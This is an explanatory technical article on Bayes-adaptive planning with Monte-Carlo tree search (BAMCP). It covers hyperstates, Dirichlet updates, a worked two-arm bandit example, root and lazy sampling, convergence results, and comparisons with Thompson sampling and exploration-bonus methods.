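# Bayes-adaptive planning with Monte-Carlo search: acting while learning an unknown environment, and why it is hard to scale

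## What does it take to act well in an environment you do not know?

Bayes-adaptive planning is a way of choosing actions in an environment that the decision-maker, called the agent, only partly understands. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the ways the environment might work and revises it after every observation. Before each action, it looks ahead and weighs both the rewards the action may bring and what it will learn from taking it. The number of possible futures grows so fast that exact calculation works only for very small problems. Since the early 2010s, researchers have approximated the calculation with Monte-Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. The subject belongs to Bayesian reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that applies Bayesian statistics to learning by trial and error. Control engineers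 have studied the same problem since 1960 under the name dual control.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses an online shop as its running example. The shop shows each customer a series of product suggestions, the customer responds to each one, and the shop tries to maximize its total profit. If it knew how likely each response was, it would only have to plan. In practice, it has to learn these probabilities from the same customers it is trying to sell to.

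### The model and the unknowns

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In the shop, the state might be the contents of the customer's basket, and the action might be the next suggestion.

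A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it produces, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Because chance affects the rewards, we compare policies by their expected return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a reward fourteen steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

When the agent knows all these numbers, the highest expected return V(s) that it can get from state s satisfies the Bellman equation:

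V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Dynamic programming solves the equation by starting from a guess at V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side until the values converge. In each state, the best policy takes the action that achieves the maximum.

Suppose now that the agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a). It starts with a prior p(T), a probability distribution over the possible values of T before it has any data. After a history h = s₁a₁s₂a₂…sₜ of states and actions, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, p(T | h) ∝ p(h | T) p(T). This update shifts weight toward the values of T that make the observed transitions more probable.

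For a finite set of next states, the Dirichlet distribution is a convenient prior because updating it amounts to counting. It has a positive number φᵢ, called a count, for each next state, and the predicted probability of next state i is φᵢ divided by the sum of all the counts. When the agent sees a transition, it adds 1 to the matching count. Suppose the shop shows a certain advertisement to customers with an empty basket, who may add the product, browse on or leave. Starting counts of (1, 1, 1) give each response a probability of one third. If three of the first four customers browse on and one leaves, the counts become (1, 4, 2) and the predicted probabilities 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7. Starting counts of (10, 10, 10), equivalent to thirty imaginary customers, would become (10, 13, 11) after the same four visits, and the predicted probability of browsing on would still be only 38%. If the prior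 treats different state-action pairs as independent, these observations don't change the counts for any other pair. A prior can also link the pairs, so that one observation is evidence about many of them. Bayes' rule still applies, but simple counting may no longer be enough.

### Exploring and exploiting

An agent that learns while it acts must choose between exploiting, which means taking the action that looks best on present evidence, and exploring, which means taking an action that may yield less reward now but will inform later choices. For example, a shop that always shows the advertisement with the best record so far may never discover that another one sells better, but if it keeps trying alternatives, it gives up sales.

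Van Hee (1978), in a monograph on controlling processes with incompletely known transition laws, points out that, except in trivial situations, no policy does at least as well as all others under every value of the unknown parameters. Comparing policies therefore requires a further criterion. One could judge each policy by its worst case. The Bayesian criterion instead averages a policy's expected return over the prior, and the policy with the highest average is the Bayes-optimal policy. The prior can express a belief about the environment or, as van Hee remarks, serve as a set of weights for how much each possible environment matters to the decision-maker.

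### Turning ignorance into part of the state

The Bayes-adaptive MDP, or BAMDP, turns the search for the Bayes-optimal policy into a planning problem with no unknown parameters in it.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) begins by enlarging the state, pairing the environment's state s with the whole history h. The pair ⟨s, h⟩ is called a hyperstate, and it combines the environment's current state with what the agent knows. With a Dirichlet prior, the order of past transitions doesn't matter, so a table of transition counts φ can replace the history, and Ghavamzadeh and colleagues define the hyperstate as ⟨s, φ⟩.

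The enlarged state needs its own transition probabilities. The agent cannot use the true T, so it averages T over the posterior:

T⁺(⟨s′, has′⟩ | ⟨s, h⟩, a) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) p(T | h) dT

Here has′ is the old history h followed by the action a and the new state s′. Any other successor history has probability zero. Rewards are unchanged, so R⁺(⟨s, h⟩, a) = R(s, a).

The agent can compute everything on the right-hand side. It does not know T, but the prior and the history determine p(T | h). It can also compute how each outcome s′ would change its posterior, using Bayes' rule. In the shop, showing the advertisement once more at counts (1, 4, 2) leads to (2, 4, 2) with probability 1/7, to (1, 5, 2) with probability 4/7 and to (1, 4, 3) with probability 2/7. Uncertainty about T is now part of the randomness in which hyperstate comes next. The process is Markov because the present hyperstate already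 holds all the evidence relevant to the next one.

The BAMDP is thus an MDP like any other, if a very large one, and it has a Bellman equation. With counts it reads:

V(s, φ) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ (φₛₐₛ′ / Σₛ″ φₛₐₛ″) V(s′, φ′) ]

where φ′ is φ with 1 added to the count for the transition from s to s′ under a.

A policy that is optimal in the BAMDP also maximizes expected return in the unknown environment, averaged over the prior. If T is drawn from the prior and the agent follows any rule for choosing actions from histories, the probability of a particular history is the product of its transition probabilities under T, averaged over the prior. In the BAMDP, the probability of that history is the product of one-step predictions, each made from the posterior at that point. The two probabilities are equal by the chain rule of probability, so every policy has the same expected return in both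 settings.

The agent explores because V is evaluated at the updated φ′. An informative action leads to hyperstates in which the agent can choose better. Those hyperstates have higher values, and the Bellman equation includes them in the value of the action. An agent that planned with T fixed at its current average would need an added incentive to explore, such as a bonus for rarely used actions. Planning in the BAMDP requires no bonus, and information that could not change a later choice adds nothing to an action's value.

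On average over the prior, a Bayes-optimal policy generally does worse than a policy optimal for the true model, and never better. Guez and colleagues note that the two are equal when, for instance, the prior admits only the true model. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, attribute the gap to the steps the agent uses to identify its environment. Once the posterior has concentrated on a single model, the Bayes-optimal policy is the same as the ordinary optimal policy for that model.

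### Two arms

In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines, called arms. The following case with two arms is small enough to work by hand. One arm pays 0.5 on every pull. The other pays 1 with a fixed probability θ, which the agent does not know, and otherwise pays nothing. A Beta(α, β) distribution, which is the Dirichlet distribution for two outcomes, represents the agent's belief about θ. The predicted chance that the second arm pays is α/(α + β). Each payout from that arm adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 1 to β.

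Let the prior be Beta(1,1), which makes all values of θ equally likely. The unknown arm's expected payout is then 0.5, exactly that of the safe arm. The agent has two pulls and no discounting. Taking the safe arm twice yields 1.0. If the agent tries the unknown arm first, it expects 0.5 from that pull. Half the time the arm pays, the posterior becomes Beta(2,1) with a predicted chance of 2/3, and the agent stays. The other half of the time the posterior becomes Beta(1,2), the predicted chance drops to 1/3, and the agent goes back to the safe arm. In total:

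1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 13/12 ≈ 1.083

The extra 0.083 is the value of the information. An agent that kept the payout chance fixed at 0.5 would rate every plan equally, at 1.0. It would also wrongly put the probability of two payouts in a row at 1/4. The BAMDP gives 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, which is the average of θ² over the uniform prior. If the agent takes the safe arm first and the unknown arm second, it expects only 1.0, because it has no choices left when it learns the result.

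Now start from Beta(1,2), as if the agent had already seen one failure. Trying the unknown arm first is worth

1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 0.833

against 1.0 for the safe arm. Even a payout would only raise the posterior to Beta(2,2), where the unknown arm draws level with the safe one. Nothing the agent could see on the first pull would improve the second, and it would give up 1/6 for no benefit.

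With an endless horizon and a discount factor of 0.95 the answer reverses. The safe arm for ever is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10. Consider a crude plan: pull the unknown arm, and if it fails take the safe arm from then on; if it pays, pull it a second time, and stay with it for ever if it pays again, otherwise return to the safe arm for good. Two payouts bring the posterior to Beta(3,2), with a predicted chance of 0.6, and staying is then worth 0.6 × 20 = 12. The whole plan is worth

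1/3 + 0.95 × [ 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.95 × (1/2 × 12 + 1/2 × 10)) ] ≈ 10.13

It beats the safe arm even though it ignores all evidence after the second pull. An agent that chose by the posterior mean alone would never try the unknown arm, because its mean of 1/3 is below the safe arm's 0.5.

Guez and colleagues tabulate the right decision for this pair of arms in the supplement to their paper, at the same discount factor. Within the range they tabulate, the unknown arm is the better choice whenever β ≤ α + 1, including Beta(1,2), and from α = 6 upwards also when β = α + 2. They get these answers from the Gittins index, a number that depends only on one arm's posterior. Every rule for when to stop pulling the arm has a ratio of expected discounted reward up to the stop to expected discounted number of pulls, and the index is the largest ratio that any rule can reach. The crude plan above,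 as a stopping rule, gives about 2.297/4.325 = 0.531, so the index at Beta(1,2) is at least 0.531, which exceeds the safe arm's 0.5.

John Gittins proved in 1979 that always pulling the arm with the highest index maximizes expected discounted reward. The number of states in the joint problem grows exponentially with the number of arms. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that the theorem avoids this because one can calculate each arm's index separately. The values of two choices can be very close. At Beta(17,19) the index is 0.5044, which makes the unknown arm worth 10.088, compared with 10.0836 for taking the safe arm first.

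The trick depends on each bandit arm staying exactly as it was while the agent pulls another. In a general MDP, an action also moves the environment to a different state with different options, so the problem no longer splits into independent pieces. Duff and Barto point out in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* that the indices solve bandits relatively efficiently, while computing the Bayes-optimal policy for a general MDP takes a prohibitive amount of work.

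The same Bayes-optimal rule performs best on average over the prior, but it can leave the agent on the worse arm permanently. From Beta(1,1), two failures in a row lead to Beta(1,3), where the optimal choice is the safe arm. Pulling the safe arm gives no information about the other one, so the posterior never changes again and the agent never goes back. If θ is 0.6, this happens 16% of the time, and the agent loses an average of 0.1 per pull from then on.

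### An unknown model as a hidden state

The agent in an MDP sees the state, but in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) it receives only observations, whose probabilities depend on the state and the action. A shop that cannot see a customer's age or willingness to buy faces a POMDP. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over states, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. The belief summarizes everything in the history that matters for future decisions, so it can serve as the state of a larger, fully observable MDP, called the belief-MDP.

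An environment with an unknown model can be treated as a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, T), where s is the environment's state and T is the full set of transition parameters. After an action, s changes with the probabilities in T, while T stays fixed. The agent observes the new state s′, so its belief only has to cover T, and the POMDP update reduces to the earlier posterior update, b′(T) ∝ T(s′ | s, a) b(T). The BAMDP is the belief-MDP of this POMDP. In the two-arm problem, the hidden part is θ, and each pull of the unknown arm gives an observation about it. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues caution that recasting a POMDP as a belief-MDP does not in itself save computation. It does allow methods built for one kind of problem to be used on the other, and the tree search that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2012 uses a central technique from a POMDP planner.

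### Where the idea came from

The construction is much older than its name. In their RAND Corporation paper *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, Bellman and Kalaba (1959) combined the state of a physical system with what they called an "information pattern" and wrote a recurrence over the two. In their worked example, a controller steers a quantity that also receives a random push of 1 or 0 at each step, and the controller does not know the probability of a push. The information pattern is in principle an entire probability distribution, but they observed that the counts of pushes and non-pushes so far determine it. The same counts update the Beta distribution in the two-arm problem. In *On adaptive control processes*, Bellman and Kalaba (1959) also treated a feedback device that has to hold a system near an unstable equilibrium while it learns the statistics of the force disturbing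 the system. Arumugam and Singh credit Bellman and Kalaba with the earliest formulation of Bayesian reinforcement learning, although the two cite applications of the technique from 1956 and 1958.

The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described this problem in 1960 and called it dual control. *A New Heuristic Approach for Dual Control* paraphrases him as saying that a controller's actions must partly investigate and partly direct. According to *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), ordinary adaptive control takes account only of past observations, while dual control also takes account of future ones. The same paper notes that the term later came to include methods that only approximate the ideal. Researchers still use Feldbaum's related notion of a "dual effect", the interplay between what a control does to the system and what it does to the estimate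 of the unknowns. *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) identifies this effect with the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

J. J. Martin's 1967 book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* applied the approach to Markov chains with unknown transition probabilities, solving the enlarged problem by successive approximation. According to van Hee, Martin's examples took a great deal of computing time even with only two states and two actions, and in 1973 Satia and Lave regarded four states and two actions as a problem of moderate size. Theoretical work had made more progress. In 1970 Hinderer gave the first systematic proof that the original and enlarged problems are equivalent, for countable states and actions, and Rieder extended it to more general spaces over the next five years.

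*Optimal learning* (Duff, 2002), a doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts, supplied much of the current vocabulary, including the terms "Bayes-adaptive MDP" and "hyperstates". The number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon. Duff kept the full Bayesian formulation and tried to reduce the computation by using Monte-Carlo simulation and by replacing exhaustive tables with compact parameterized functions.

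## How can tree search plan for what the agent will learn?

To choose its next action, an agent only has to compare the actions available now and the futures that can follow from them, so it does not need the value of every hyperstate. Monte-Carlo tree search (MCTS) estimates the values of those actions by simulating possible futures, and it spends more simulations on the futures that look good. Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning (BAMCP), which Guez and colleagues published in 2012, applies MCTS to the BAMDP. *Scalable and Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning Based on Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2013) gives a longer account.

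### Monte-Carlo tree search

Suppose first that the agent knows its MDP and can simulate it. It can look ahead by sampling a fixed number of next states for each action, then doing the same from each of those states until it reaches a fixed depth. It then computes values from the bottom of the tree up, as in the Bellman equation. Kearns and colleagues proved that the tree required for a given accuracy does not grow with the number of states, but it is still enormous. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) gives its depth as proportional to 1/(1 − γ) × log(1/(ε(1 − γ))) and its width as proportional to m/(ε(1 − γ)), where m is the number of actions and ε is the tolerated error. With two actions, γ = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and proportionality constants of 1, the depth is 106 and the width is 400, so the tree has 400¹⁰⁶ leaves.

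Kocsis and Szepesvári tried to reduce computation by being selective about which actions to search. Discarding half of the actions at every level of a twenty-level search would cut the work by a factor of about a million. But the search has to identify the poor actions as it runs, which is itself a bandit problem. Their algorithm, UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), therefore treats each state in the tree as a separate bandit whose arms are the actions.

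The tree starts with the current state and normally grows by one node per simulation. For each action a in a state s of the tree, the search stores N(s, a), the number of simulations that have tried it, and Q(s, a), the average return that followed. N(s) is the number of visits to s. A simulation begins with selection: it moves down the tree, taking in each state the action that maximizes

Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

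while the simulator supplies the next states. When the simulation reaches a state outside the tree, the search adds a node for it, a step known as expansion. From there a simple default policy, such as choosing at random, plays on until discounting makes further rewards negligible. This part is the rollout. Finally comes the backup: for each action taken inside the tree, the search adds 1 to N and moves the average toward the return R that followed, using Q ← Q + (R − Q)/N.

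The square-root term is a bonus for rarely tried actions, and the constant c sets its weight. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a state. Eighty tried one action, with an average return of 0.6, and twenty tried another, with an average of 0.5. With c = 1, the first action scores 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84 and the second scores 0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the next simulation tries the second. Each trial of the second action shrinks its bonus, and if its average stays lower, the search returns to the first action most of the time.

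*Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?* (Wu, 2026) reduces the search to sampling a trajectory and averaging the returns that follow each visited action. On this reading, the rollout policy is what the search uses where it has no averages yet. Because Q is a plain average, it includes simulations that tried a poor action deeper in the tree only to explore, so it tends to understate the value of the best continuation.

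### The cost of updating beliefs inside the tree

The BAMDP is an MDP with known transition probabilities, so UCT applies to it directly. Guez and colleagues call this version BA-UCT. Its nodes are hyperstates ⟨s, h⟩, and each action a and next state s′ lead to a node with the longer history has′. Simulating a single step is difficult because BA-UCT draws the next state from T⁺, the average of T over the posterior p(T | h), and h is now an imagined history that differs from node to node. The search therefore needs a new posterior for every imagined history it reaches.

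Updating the posterior takes almost no computation with independent Dirichlet priors, because it only adds 1 to a count. Other priors don't allow this shortcut. The largest test problem in the 2012 paper is an infinite grid in which some cells hold a reward. Column i has an unknown parameter pᵢ, row j has an unknown parameter qⱼ, and the cell where they cross holds a reward with probability pᵢqⱼ. An empty cell may be due to a low pᵢ or a low qⱼ, so what the agent should infer about one depends on what it believes about the other, and it can't compute the posterior by counting.

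Guez and colleagues sampled from this posterior with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly proposes a random change to the current parameter values. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes the visited values follow the posterior in the long run. BA-UCT would have to run such a procedure throughout the tree.

### One simulation of BAMCP

BAMCP performs inference only at the root of the tree, the hyperstate ⟨s, h⟩ where the agent has to act. It uses root sampling, which means it draws one model Tⁱ from the posterior p(T | h) at the start of each simulation and uses that model throughout.

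Selection works as in UCT, with counts and averages stored for hyperstates. In ⟨s, h⟩, the simulation takes the action that maximizes

Q(⟨s, h⟩, a) + c √(ln N(⟨s, h⟩) / N(⟨s, h⟩, a))

The search then draws the next state s′ from Tⁱ(· | s, a), as if Tⁱ were the real environment, and moves to the node ⟨s′, has′⟩. When it reaches a hyperstate outside the tree, it adds a node there, and the rollout policy continues in the same model. The simulation stops at the depth d where γᵈ times the largest possible reward falls below a chosen precision ε. If the largest reward is 1, γ is 0.95 and ε is 0.01, that happens after 90 steps. The search then backs up the discounted returns along the path and draws a new model for the next simulation.

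When the planning time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return at the root. It observes the real next state, updates its posterior once and searches again from the new hyperstate.

For K simulations of depth D, BA-UCT draws O(DK) samples from posteriors that change along every simulated path. BAMCP draws O(K) samples, all from the posterior at the root, and needs only one belief update per real action. With 10,000 simulations of 90 steps, BAMCP draws 10,000 samples, while BA-UCT draws up to 900,000.

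With independent Dirichlet priors, a search could save work by merging all nodes that have the same state and transition counts. Guez and colleagues tried this and found only a marginal improvement. They explain that UCT tends to concentrate on one of several equivalent paths anyway.

### Where root sampling came from

*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced root sampling as part of POMCP (partially observable Monte-Carlo planning). The agent in a POMDP cannot see the state, so POMCP builds its tree from histories of actions and observations. Each simulation draws a start state from the agent's current belief and passes it to a simulator, which produces the later states, observations and rewards. The search chooses actions from the simulated history alone and never computes a belief inside the tree.

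Silver and Veness used the method on a version of the game Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and a partially observable PacMan with about 10⁵⁶. Even one exact Bayesian update over so many states would take too much computation, so POMCP represents the belief as a set of particles, each a guess at the hidden state. After a real action and observation, it picks particles at random, simulates the action from each, and keeps the resulting state if the simulated observation matches the real one.

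When the model is unknown, the hidden state is the pair (s, T). Sampling a start state at the root then means sampling a model, and POMCP's search becomes the core of BAMCP. BAMCP does not need POMCP's particles because the agent observes s and can sample T from an exact posterior or by a method such as Metropolis–Hastings.

### Why the simulations sort themselves

Root sampling accounts for learning, even though every simulation runs in a fixed model and nothing in the tree applies Bayes' rule. The following example shows where the learning happens.

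Suppose there are only two possible models and the posterior at the root gives them equal weight. A certain action succeeds with probability 0.9 in model A and 0.1 in model B. Of 1,000 simulations that start with this action, about 500 carry each model. About 450 of the simulations with model A succeed, and about 50 of those with model B. The node that follows a success thus receives 500 simulations, 90% of them carrying model A. Bayes' rule gives the same figure:

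(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If all 500 simulations repeat the action, 450 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1 = 410 of them, or 82%, succeed again. At the node that follows a failure, the mix is 50 to 450, so the chance of success is 18%. The search can therefore choose different actions at the two nodes, which raises the estimated value of the first, informative action.

A planner that used the average of the two models would put the chance of success at 0.5 in both nodes, so the first outcome would not affect its prediction of the second. Drawing a new model from the root posterior at every step would have the same defect, because the model drawn for the second step would not depend on the one that produced the first outcome.

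The general proof goes by induction on the length of the history. The claim is that a simulation that reaches a node with history h carries a model distributed according to p(T | h). At the root this is true because the search draws models from that very posterior. Assume that it is true at some node h, and let the simulation choose action a there. The choice depends on h and on the results of earlier simulations, but not on the model that the present simulation carries, so the distribution of models is the same after the choice. A simulation with model T then moves to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). Models that arrive at has′ therefore have the distribution

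p(T | h) × T(s′ | s, a), rescaled to integrate to 1

which is the posterior p(T | has′) by Bayes' rule. The overall probability of moving to s′ is the integral of that product over T, and this integral is T⁺. So for any policy, BAMCP generates each history with the same probability as BA-UCT. Silver and Veness had proved a corresponding result for POMCP.

The equality is between probabilities, which a finite search only approximates. If ten simulations have reached a node, the search has ten sampled models from which to estimate what the agent would believe there. Histories that are unlikely under the current posterior get few simulations, even when they would completely change the agent's beliefs.

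The proof requires that actions in the tree do not depend on the sampled model. Suppose the search instead took the action whenever it drew model A and a different action whenever it drew model B. Every simulation that took the action would then use model A, so the estimated chance of success would be 0.9 instead of 0.5. The search would be evaluating a plan that the agent cannot carry out, because the agent does not know which model is true.

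The search must also draw next states from the sampled model without altering the model's probabilities. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that double progressive widening, a common technique for continuous problems, violates this condition. The technique keeps a finite list of next states for each action and adds to it as visits accumulate. Between additions, it sends the simulation to the least visited state on the list, regardless of what the model predicts. In the two-model example, success and failure would soon receive equal numbers of simulations from both models, so the node after a success would hold an almost even mix of the two models. Chen and colleagues therefore went back to updating beliefs inside the tree, which is practical for them because their belief is just a list of weights on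 a small set of learned models.

### Drawing only the parameters a simulation needs

Drawing one model per simulation can still take a lot of computation if the model is large, because a complete model has a probability distribution for every pair of state and action. One of the 2012 test problems is a maze with 264 states, so a complete model has 264 distributions for each action, but a 90-step simulation uses at most 90 in total. In the infinite grid, a complete draw would never finish.

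POMCP draws the entire hidden state at the start of a simulation, whereas BAMCP uses lazy sampling, which draws a parameter only when the simulation first needs it. If the parameters of different state-action pairs are independent, the search can draw each one from its own posterior. If they depend on shared quantities, the simulation draws those quantities first, then draws each parameter conditional on everything drawn so far. By the chain rule of probability, the sampled parameters have the same joint distribution as they would in a complete draw. In the grid, rows and columns the agent has no evidence about still follow the prior, so a simulation can draw their parameters when it enters them.

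A simulation must keep each value it draws and reuse it if it returns to the same state and action. Otherwise it would in effect switch models partway through, and the sorting in the two-model example would no longer work.

In the maze, Guez and colleagues found that lazy sampling was 35 times faster than drawing whole models. Planning time per action is usually limited, so faster sampling allows more simulations.

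### Learning the rollout policy

The search uses a rollout to estimate the value of each hyperstate it visits for the first time, and with few simulations these first estimates strongly influence the search. Random play gives poor estimates where rewards require a long, exact sequence of actions. In the maze, the agent has to collect flags and carry them to a goal, and random play rarely does that quickly.

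BAMCP learns a better rollout policy from the agent's real experience using Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state from observed transitions without building a model. After a transition from s to s′ under action a with reward r, Q-learning moves its estimate for a in s toward r plus γ times the highest estimate in s′. Guez and colleagues let the rollout take the action with the highest estimate half the time and a random action the other half. Always taking the action with the highest estimate could exploit the agent's current knowledge too soon. The learning adds negligible computation.

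These estimates depend only on the environment's state, so the rollout policy does not adapt to what happens during a rollout. Information has value only if it changes a later choice, and in BAMCP that choice has to be inside the tree. In the two-arm problem with a Beta(1,1) prior and two pulls, suppose the search tries the unknown arm first and a rollout then picks the arm for the second pull at random. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, the same as for taking the safe arm twice. The estimate can approach the correct 13/12 only after the tree has separate nodes for a payout and a failure and the search has begun to choose differently in them. If information becomes useful only after many steps, the tree has to grow that deep before its averages reflect the benefit.

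Guez and colleagues also mention rollouts that depend on the sampled model. These usually take more computation and can be too optimistic, because they may use knowledge of the true model that the agent would not have.

### What the convergence theorem establishes

Guez and colleagues state that, as the number of simulations grows, BAMCP's value at the root converges in probability to within ε/(1 − γ) of the Bayes-optimal value. This tolerance is 0.2 when ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, and it arises because simulations are cut off. The theorem requires a suitable exploration constant c, such as one greater than the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. In the maze, where the reward can reach 3, that example would put c above 60, but the reported experiments used c = 3.

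The theorem also implies that the bias of the root's value should shrink as O(log n / n) once the root has enough visits n. Both parts of the theorem follow from the results of Kocsis and Szepesvári, because BAMCP generates histories with the same probabilities as BA-UCT, and BA-UCT is UCT on a particular MDP. Silver and Veness derived the same rate for POMCP in the same way, so both papers depend on the 2006 analysis. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* only sketches the main proof, but a separate account by Kocsis and colleagues from the same year gives a fuller version.

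The rate comes from the exploratory trials included in each average. In a bandit with fixed payout probabilities, the upper-confidence rule tries an inferior arm roughly log n / Δ² times in n pulls, where Δ is the difference in expected payout between the best arm and that one. The resulting loss, averaged over n pulls, is of order log n / n. Kocsis and Szepesvári extended this reasoning up the tree level by level. At each level they needed the average returns to concentrate exponentially, meaning large deviations from the expected value become exponentially unlikely.

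Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that this step fails. The original proof used an independence property that an action's returns lack above the lowest level, because they come from bandit rules further down that are still learning. The step probably can't be proved another way, since Audibert and colleagues had shown in 2009 that the losses of the upper-confidence rule concentrate only polynomially, even with fixed payout probabilities. The logarithmic bonus grows so slowly that a run of bad luck on the best arm, of length proportional to log n, can keep the rule away from that arm for most of n pulls. The probability of such a run falls only as a power of n.

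Shah and colleagues repaired the analysis by changing the algorithm's exploration bonus to one proportional to N(s)^(1/4) / N(s, a)^(1/2). Ignoring constants, after 10,000 visits to a state, an action tried 100 times gets a bonus of 1.0, compared with 0.30 under UCT. The larger bonus makes the search return to neglected actions more often, so early bad luck is less likely to make it overlook a good one. It also raises the number of trials of an inferior action over n simulations from order log n to order √n. The bound on the bias therefore becomes O(n^(−1/2)), plus a discounted term for errors in the values used at the bottom of the tree. Again ignoring constants, n^(−1/2) takes a million simulations to fall to 0.001, while log n / n takes about 9,100.

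This first proof covered only deterministic transitions. A BAMDP almost always has random ones, even when the real environment is deterministic, because an agent that is unsure of the model cannot predict the next state. Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann (2024) proved the O(n^(−1/2)) rate for stochastic MDPs in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. They combined action values with a power mean, which generalizes the ordinary average. They note that the 2022 journal version of Shah and colleagues' paper covered the stochastic case in an appendix, with a high-level argument that did not spell out the algorithm. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025) also extended the polynomial bounds to stochastic transitions in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*.

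Root sampling reproduces BA-UCT's distribution under any selection rule that ignores the sampled model, so the new rate also applies to a BAMCP that uses the polynomial bonus. The rate depends on the assumptions of Dam and colleagues' analysis, including fixed-length simulations and one action that is clearly better than the others. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) has since adapted polynomial bonuses to agents that consider risk as well as expected return.

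BAMCP as published uses the logarithmic bonus, and the O(log n / n) rate has no valid proof for that version, though it may still be true. In September 2026, *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* still described convergence guarantees under logarithmic bonuses as unclear, and Dam and colleagues write that such bonuses are not sufficient to prove convergence.

That verdict is too strong if it includes convergence in the limit, without a rate. Suppose the search has finite depth and finitely many actions and next states. An action's bonus grows without bound while the action goes untried, so every action is tried infinitely often. At the lowest level, the averages therefore approach the true values by the law of large numbers. Once they are close, the search picks an inferior action only while its bonus makes up for the difference in value Δ, which limits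 that action to the order of log n / Δ² of the node's n trials. That share shrinks to zero as n grows, so the node's average approaches the value of its best action, and the same reasoning applies one level higher. The argument works for any positive c, including the 3 used in the experiments. It gives no rate because it doesn't limit how long the averages take to settle, and UCT can take extremely long on trees where the best path lies among poor ones.

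Guez and colleagues tested convergence on the two-arm problem with γ = 0.95, where the Gittins index gives the correct arm. For each posterior and number of simulations, they measured how often BAMCP chose that arm in 50 runs. As the number of simulations grows, BAMCP approaches the correct choice even where the posterior mean favors the wrong arm, though slowly when the two arms are nearly equal in value.

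At Beta(17,19) the two choices differ by only 0.0044 in expected return. A simulation that keeps pulling the unknown arm has an expected return of 20θ, which has a standard deviation of about 1.6 when θ is sampled from this posterior. Reducing the standard error of the average to 0.0044 would take roughly 140,000 such simulations. A wrong choice in such a case barely lowers the agent's expected return.

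## Does planning for information beat simpler ways of exploring?

BAMCP may run thousands of simulations before each action. Other Bayesian methods also keep a posterior over models, but they choose actions by a simpler rule that leads the agent to try unfamiliar actions without working out what it would learn from them. BAMCP only approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, and a rough approximation can do worse than a good simple rule.

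### How the rivals choose an action

Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson. The agent draws one model from its posterior, solves it as an ordinary MDP and takes the action that is best in that model. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) points out that the method does not try to solve the larger problem over beliefs. The agent explores because an uncertain posterior produces varied samples, some of which make a little-known action look good. In the two-arm problem with a safe arm that pays 0.5, the sampled θ exceeds 0.5 with probability 1/8 at Beta(1,3), so the agent still tries the unknown arm about once in eight pulls. The Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.95 never tries it again.

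BOSS ("best of sampled set"), which Asmuth and colleagues introduced in 2009, draws several models and merges them into one. In each state of the merged model, the agent picks both an action and the sampled model that determines its outcome. The plan is optimistic because it always relies on the most favorable sample. SBOSS, a 2010 refinement by Castro and Precup, draws more samples for state-action pairs whose outcomes are more uncertain, and resamples only after the posterior has changed enough.

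The Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB), which Kolter and Ng published in 2009, averages the posterior into a single model and adds a bonus to the rewards for rarely tried actions. The bonus is a constant β divided by a count of past experience. With β = 2, the bonus is 2 when the count is 1 and 0.1 when the count is 20. The agent solves this modified problem as if the model were certain, takes one action and updates its counts.

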